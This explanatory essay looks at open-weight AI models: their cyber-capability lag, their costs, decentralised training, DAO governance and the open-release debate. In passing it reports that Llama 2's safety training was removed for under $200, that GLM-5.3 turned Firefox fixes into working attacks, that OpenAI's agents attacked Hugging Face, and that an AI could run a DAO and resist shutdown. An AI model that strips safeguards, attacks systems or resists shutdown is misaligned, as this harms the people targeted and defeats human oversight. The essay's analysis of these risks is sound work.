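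*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older.

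Those lags of four to seven months were shorter than the six to ten months AISI had found for most of 2025. They may have lengthened since, because AISI observed some of the largest jumps in its testing from two closed models in April 2026 and warned that open-weight models might not match them as quickly. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

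Open-weight models lag closed ones by about half a year, which is short enough to limit monopoly prices. A business that can manage with the abilities closed models had six months ago doesn't have to accept a closed developer's terms. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes the newest open-weight models as capable of many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue, and says this wasn't true of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025.

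But six months could be a long time for a company that had automated its own research. If its systems sped up progress tenfold, it could make five years of progress at the old pace before anyone else had a copy of the model it started with.

### What it costs to run one

Large open-weight models are free to download but cost money to run. DeepSeek's V3 model, which R1 builds on, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes of memory, far more than any single chip has. They fit on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which has about 1,130 gigabytes. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs about $210,000 a year (8 × $3 × 8,760 hours).

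A hospital with strict privacy rules might pay that to keep patients' records on its own machines. Most users would rather rent time on somebody else's copy, which can be very cheap. AISI calculated that a long hacking test would cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models at advertised prices, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was much less capable in that test, so the price difference makes it look like better value than it was.

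In a 2025 interview, Dario Amodei called open release a "red herring" because somebody still has to host a large model and make it run fast. He is right that most people will depend on a host, but hosts of an open-weight model have to compete because customers can get the same model from another company. Customers of a closed model can only switch to a different model, and may have to rebuild software that relied on the old one.

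Releasing a model's weights also does little to equalise how many copies of it people can run. With the computing power it was using in December 2025, OpenAI could run about 70 times as many copies of the same model as Europe's JUPITER supercomputer. For someone who wants an automated workforce, the number of copies may matter more than who else has the weights.

### Who pays for the training

A company that publishes a model's weights lets its competitors sell access to the model, so it usually needs another reason to pay for the training. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, which paid for its research. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of buying the chips, so a new competitor would need far more.

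DeepSeek's training still used unusually little computing. Epoch AI estimates that its later V3.2 model took 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, compared with 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, but if it is about right, that model used more than 100 times as much computing for a similar score on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek released V3.2 about five months after Grok 4, when better methods were available.

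DeepSeek alone decided what R1 would and wouldn't say, and the model avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a modified version that discussed them. Perplexity didn't need DeepSeek's permission, which shows that open weights can disperse some decisions even if one company made all the original ones. However, Perplexity couldn't see the training data, which DeepSeek kept private.

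Meta's reasons for open release were commercial too. In his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models isn't Meta's main source of income. Meta had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps, and he didn't want it to depend on a competitor's closed platform again. Meta would also benefit if outside developers improved its Llama models.

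A company can stop releasing model weights whenever its interests change. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. Muse Spark, which succeeded the Llama models in April 2026, was closed. In August Meta released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower its barriers to open models. Alibaba published the weights of some of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, a larger one, for paying customers.

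Neither company could take back the weights it had already published. But old weights lose value quickly when better models appear every few months, so people who rely on open-weight models also rely on a few companies to keep publishing new ones. The leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's and AISI's comparisons all came from China, where the government could pressure companies to stop publishing them.

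### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Most developers publish and download open-weight models through Hugging Face. Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the site open.

Nvidia has a good reason to keep that promise. It sells chips to almost everyone who runs AI, so it gains when thousands of businesses can run their own models instead of buying from a few developers. Those developers are also the customers best able to design their own chips, as Google already does.

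Nvidia could favour itself in small ways, such as by giving prominence to models that run best on its chips or being slow to support a rival's hardware. Developers would keep their access to every model but might gradually find it easier to use Nvidia for everything. They could move to another site, since the files are easy to copy, but most people will look for a model where all the others are. A site with many independent contributors can still have one owner, as Wikia did.

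### A publicly funded model

Apertus, an open-weight model released in September 2025, doesn't depend on a company's business plan because two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of the text wasn't in English.

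The developers published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data, so other researchers can check what went into the model or, if they have the chips, train a different one from the same materials. The developers also left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their text.

Apertus is much weaker than the best models of its time. Its developers compared it with Llama 3, which Meta had released in 2024. Lack of computing power isn't the whole explanation. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and token, which gives

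6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

This is about 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek used a more efficient design, in which only a small part of the model processes each token, and had several years of experience. A government that buys enough chips would still have to hire or train people who know how to use them.

When a model is publicly funded, officials and academics decide its direction rather than investors. Swiss voters still have little direct influence over Apertus, but their parliament can question how the institutions behind it spend public money.

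### How DiLoCo works

Each of these developers, public or private, trained its models on chips in one building or a few connected ones. In ordinary training, each chip uses its share of the data to calculate how the model's parameters should change. The chips then average their results and all apply the same update. A large training run can repeat this hundreds of thousands of times, so the chips need extremely fast connections.

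A model with 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending it over a home connection of 100 megabits a second takes 1,600 seconds. With one such transfer at every step, 100,000 training steps would take about five years, even if the calculations took no time.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describe a way to exchange updates much less often. They divide training into many short "inner" steps and occasional "outer" steps:

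1. Every group of chips, called a worker, starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each worker trains its copy for 500 inner steps without contacting the others.
3. The workers work out how far each copy has moved from the starting point, and average those changes.
4. An outer step applies the average change to the shared model, and each worker receives the result and begins again.

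Suppose a parameter starts at 10. One worker ends up with 8 and another with 9, so the average change is −1.5. The simplest outer step would set the shared value to 8.5. DiLoCo's outer step also uses momentum, so it moves the parameter somewhat further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction.

With one exchange every 500 steps, the 1,600 seconds average 3.2 seconds per step. Sending each number in one byte instead of two would halve this to 1.6 seconds.

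Surprisingly, the workers can train separately for long periods without ruining the model. Douillard and colleagues used eight workers to train a small language model and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Method | How often workers exchange updates | Relative time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on eight times as much data per step | Every step | 1 | 15.30 |
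| DiLoCo with eight workers | Every 500 steps | 1 | 15.02 |
| One worker taking eight times as many steps | Never | 8 | 14.72 |

With the same amount of computing, DiLoCo slightly outperformed ordinary training in the same time, but a single worker given eight times as long did better than both. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, so the results couldn't show whether the method would work for models thousands of times larger.

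### The INTELLECT models

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, tried DiLoCo on a larger model. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with machines in five countries. Thirty providers contributed, some joining or leaving partway through. The machines worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent one to seven minutes exchanging updates. At worst, they therefore spent about 84% of the time training, close to the 83% that the report gives for training across continents.

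The decentralised training of INTELLECT-1 relied on organisations and enthusiasts with expensive equipment. It used at most 112 H100 chips at once, in 14 servers, and a server of that kind costs a few hundred thousand dollars. These providers supplied the machines, but Prime Intellect and its partners designed the model.

The division of control is even clearer in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model trained to reason by attempting problems and being rewarded for correct answers. Anyone with a suitable machine could generate the attempts. Checking an attempt takes up to 100 times less work than generating it, so Prime Intellect could accept contributions from strangers and penalise those who cheated.

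Trusted central computers updated the model and sent out each new version. The contributors did most of the computing but had no control over the problems or the rewards. The project began with QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had already trained, so the largest part of the work had taken place inside a big company. Prime Intellect trained its next model, described in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), in a centralised setting.

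*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that strangers trained over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving without permission. The project paid them for updates that passed its checks. The paper reports results broadly competitive with centralised models of similar size. This is good evidence that the method can work at this scale, but models of that size were no longer at the frontier in 2026.

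### Can it reach the frontier?

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less computing power than the largest frontier runs. The computing power used in decentralised runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that rate, it would close in five years or slightly longer.

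Epoch AI doesn't expect the fast growth to last long enough. It compares decentralised training with other networks that have persuaded many people to share or buy computers.

| Training run | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | About 1/8,000 |
| A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak, over 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1/25 |
| A data centre worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 times as many |

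Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI, so the comparison is only about how much money people were willing to invest. By the time a decentralised network reached that size, frontier training runs would probably be larger too. At fivefold growth a year, they would use 125 times as much computing after three years.

Dividing training among more workers also makes it less efficient. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that eight workers need about 1.5 times as much computing as one to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computing as one data centre. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, since nobody has trained a model with close to that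 many workers.

Epoch AI thinks that engineers can overcome the slow connections between computers in decentralised training, but that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough computing power to train frontier models this decade. These projects could still produce fairly good models that no company could withdraw. Governments that plan to regulate AI by monitoring large data centres would also have trouble regulating them.

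A network with many participants may not stay decentralised. Bitcoin miners join pools to share their income, and two pools, Foundry and AntPool, have at times together coordinated about half of the network's computing power.

Large companies can use the same methods to connect their own data centres, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes from community training over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run across a dozen sites that would draw 10 gigawatts, about ten times as much as the largest AI data centre in 2026. One company could own all of these sites. DiLoCo might help the largest companies grow because they would not need to find a single site with enough electricity.

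### Voting by token holders

Decentralised training spreads the work, but someone still has to choose what to train. One proposal is to give that choice to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). A DAO's members vote with digital tokens, which they can usually buy and sell. Programs on a blockchain, a record shared by many computers, count the votes and can carry out the result.

In *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) cite "How AI Fails Us" and propose decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) as a practical way to carry out its recommendations. A DAO's members could vote on which AI projects to fund and who may use the results. All three worked for Algovera, a company that funds AI this way, and Algovera paid for the paper.

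One example from Clifton and colleagues is a 2018 petition in which about 4,000 Google employees objected to a military contract. Google let the contract lapse, but they note that the employees had no vote, so managers could reverse the decision at any time. In February 2025 Google did remove its public promise not to develop AI for weapons.

Tokens wouldn't necessarily have given those employees control, because most DAOs count one vote per token instead of one per person. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) collects the evidence on how token voting works in practice.

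| Finding | Sample |
|---|---|
| Voters who each cast over 5% of the votes on a proposal control 76.2% of the voting power | 342 DAOs |
| Turnout averages about 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary companies | The same research |
| In 7.54% of DAOs, founders, developers and other insiders have enough votes on average to decide alone | 872 DAOs |

The 76.2% figure partly reflects low turnout. If only 15 people vote and each has the same number of tokens, each casts 6.7% of the votes, so all of them count as large voters. Votes this small don't involve many people, but they don't prove that a few rich people are in charge. The figure for insiders is also less alarming than it sounds, because in more than nine out of ten DAOs they couldn't usually decide alone.

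Low turnout also makes control cheap to buy. In two large DAOs, Uniswap and the lending service Compound, voters on average use less than 10% of the tokens. If holders of 8% of the tokens vote and all of them oppose a proposal, someone who buys slightly more than 8% can still pass it. In 2024 a trader known as Humpy gathered enough tokens to win a vote directing some of Compound's funds to a vault he controlled. Other members called it an attack, although he had followed the rules.

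Clifton and colleagues acknowledge that a group could buy control of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), and that one person can hide behind many accounts. They add two dangers specific to AI. A DAO that had to consult thousands of voters about a dangerous discovery would probably leak it. An AI system could also run a DAO without people and earn money to buy more computing power, and it could be hard to shut down because its programs run on many computers.

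Companies have the same basic problem, since shareholders' votes depend on how many shares they own. But company law gives directors duties to the company and restricts insider trading. DAO members may have less protection. Balietti and colleagues cite evidence that people who manage proposals have profited by trading tokens before votes.

### The dispute over open release

In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg also argued that open release would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He thought it would be safer too, because governments and large institutions could run the same models as criminals on far more chips. This defence against misuse depends on computing power staying concentrated in organisations that use it well.

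AISI lists several practical benefits of open weights. Users can keep their data private and adapt a model to their own work, and no provider can change or withdraw it. The same features make release impossible to undo. A company with a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and fix weaknesses, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. In 2023, researchers reported that they had removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

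Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that openness was valuable in science and that he wasn't much worried about small models. But he thought continuing to release larger and larger ones was a dangerous path, because the developer loses all control over what people do with them. Amodei sells access to closed models, so he has a financial interest in this view, as Zuckerberg had in the opposite one.

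Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that restricting access to powerful models creates dangers. If only a few companies may have these models, everyone else depends on those companies, and a flaw in one model affects a huge number of users at once. Enforcing the restriction would also become harder every year, as training gets cheaper and more people learn how to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient. For example, a model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, so email filters and banks' checks are better places to stop the fraud.

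Their argument is strongest for threats that defenders can fix quickly and weaker where attackers can move faster, as with software updates. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. This cost roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Publishing the fixes had shown attackers where to look for the flaws. The browser's developers could respond by sending out updates sooner or publishing fixes later. A new disease would be harder to defend against, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months.

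Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, takes the opposite view. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, replies that criminals can change tactics in a week but hospitals can't. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has skilled engineers and most hospitals have few.

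A delay before release might be a reasonable compromise. Suppose publishing a model brings $100 million of benefits a month but might lead to an attack costing $10 billion. Three months of testing would postpone $300 million of benefits, and would reveal the danger half the time. If the chance of an attack is 2%, testing saves $100 million on average, which isn't worth the wait. If the chance is 10%, testing saves $500 million, which is worth it. The calculation leaves out the power the developer gains from being the only one with the model for those three months.

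Delays also work only if other developers accept them. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that debating which trusted users should get the best closed hacking models no longer makes much sense, because open-weight models are advancing so quickly. AISI's figures suggest that closed access still gives defenders a few months to prepare. But a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly covers only closed ones, so a company could face less official scrutiny for releasing an open-weight model, even though it can't withdraw the model later as it could a closed one.
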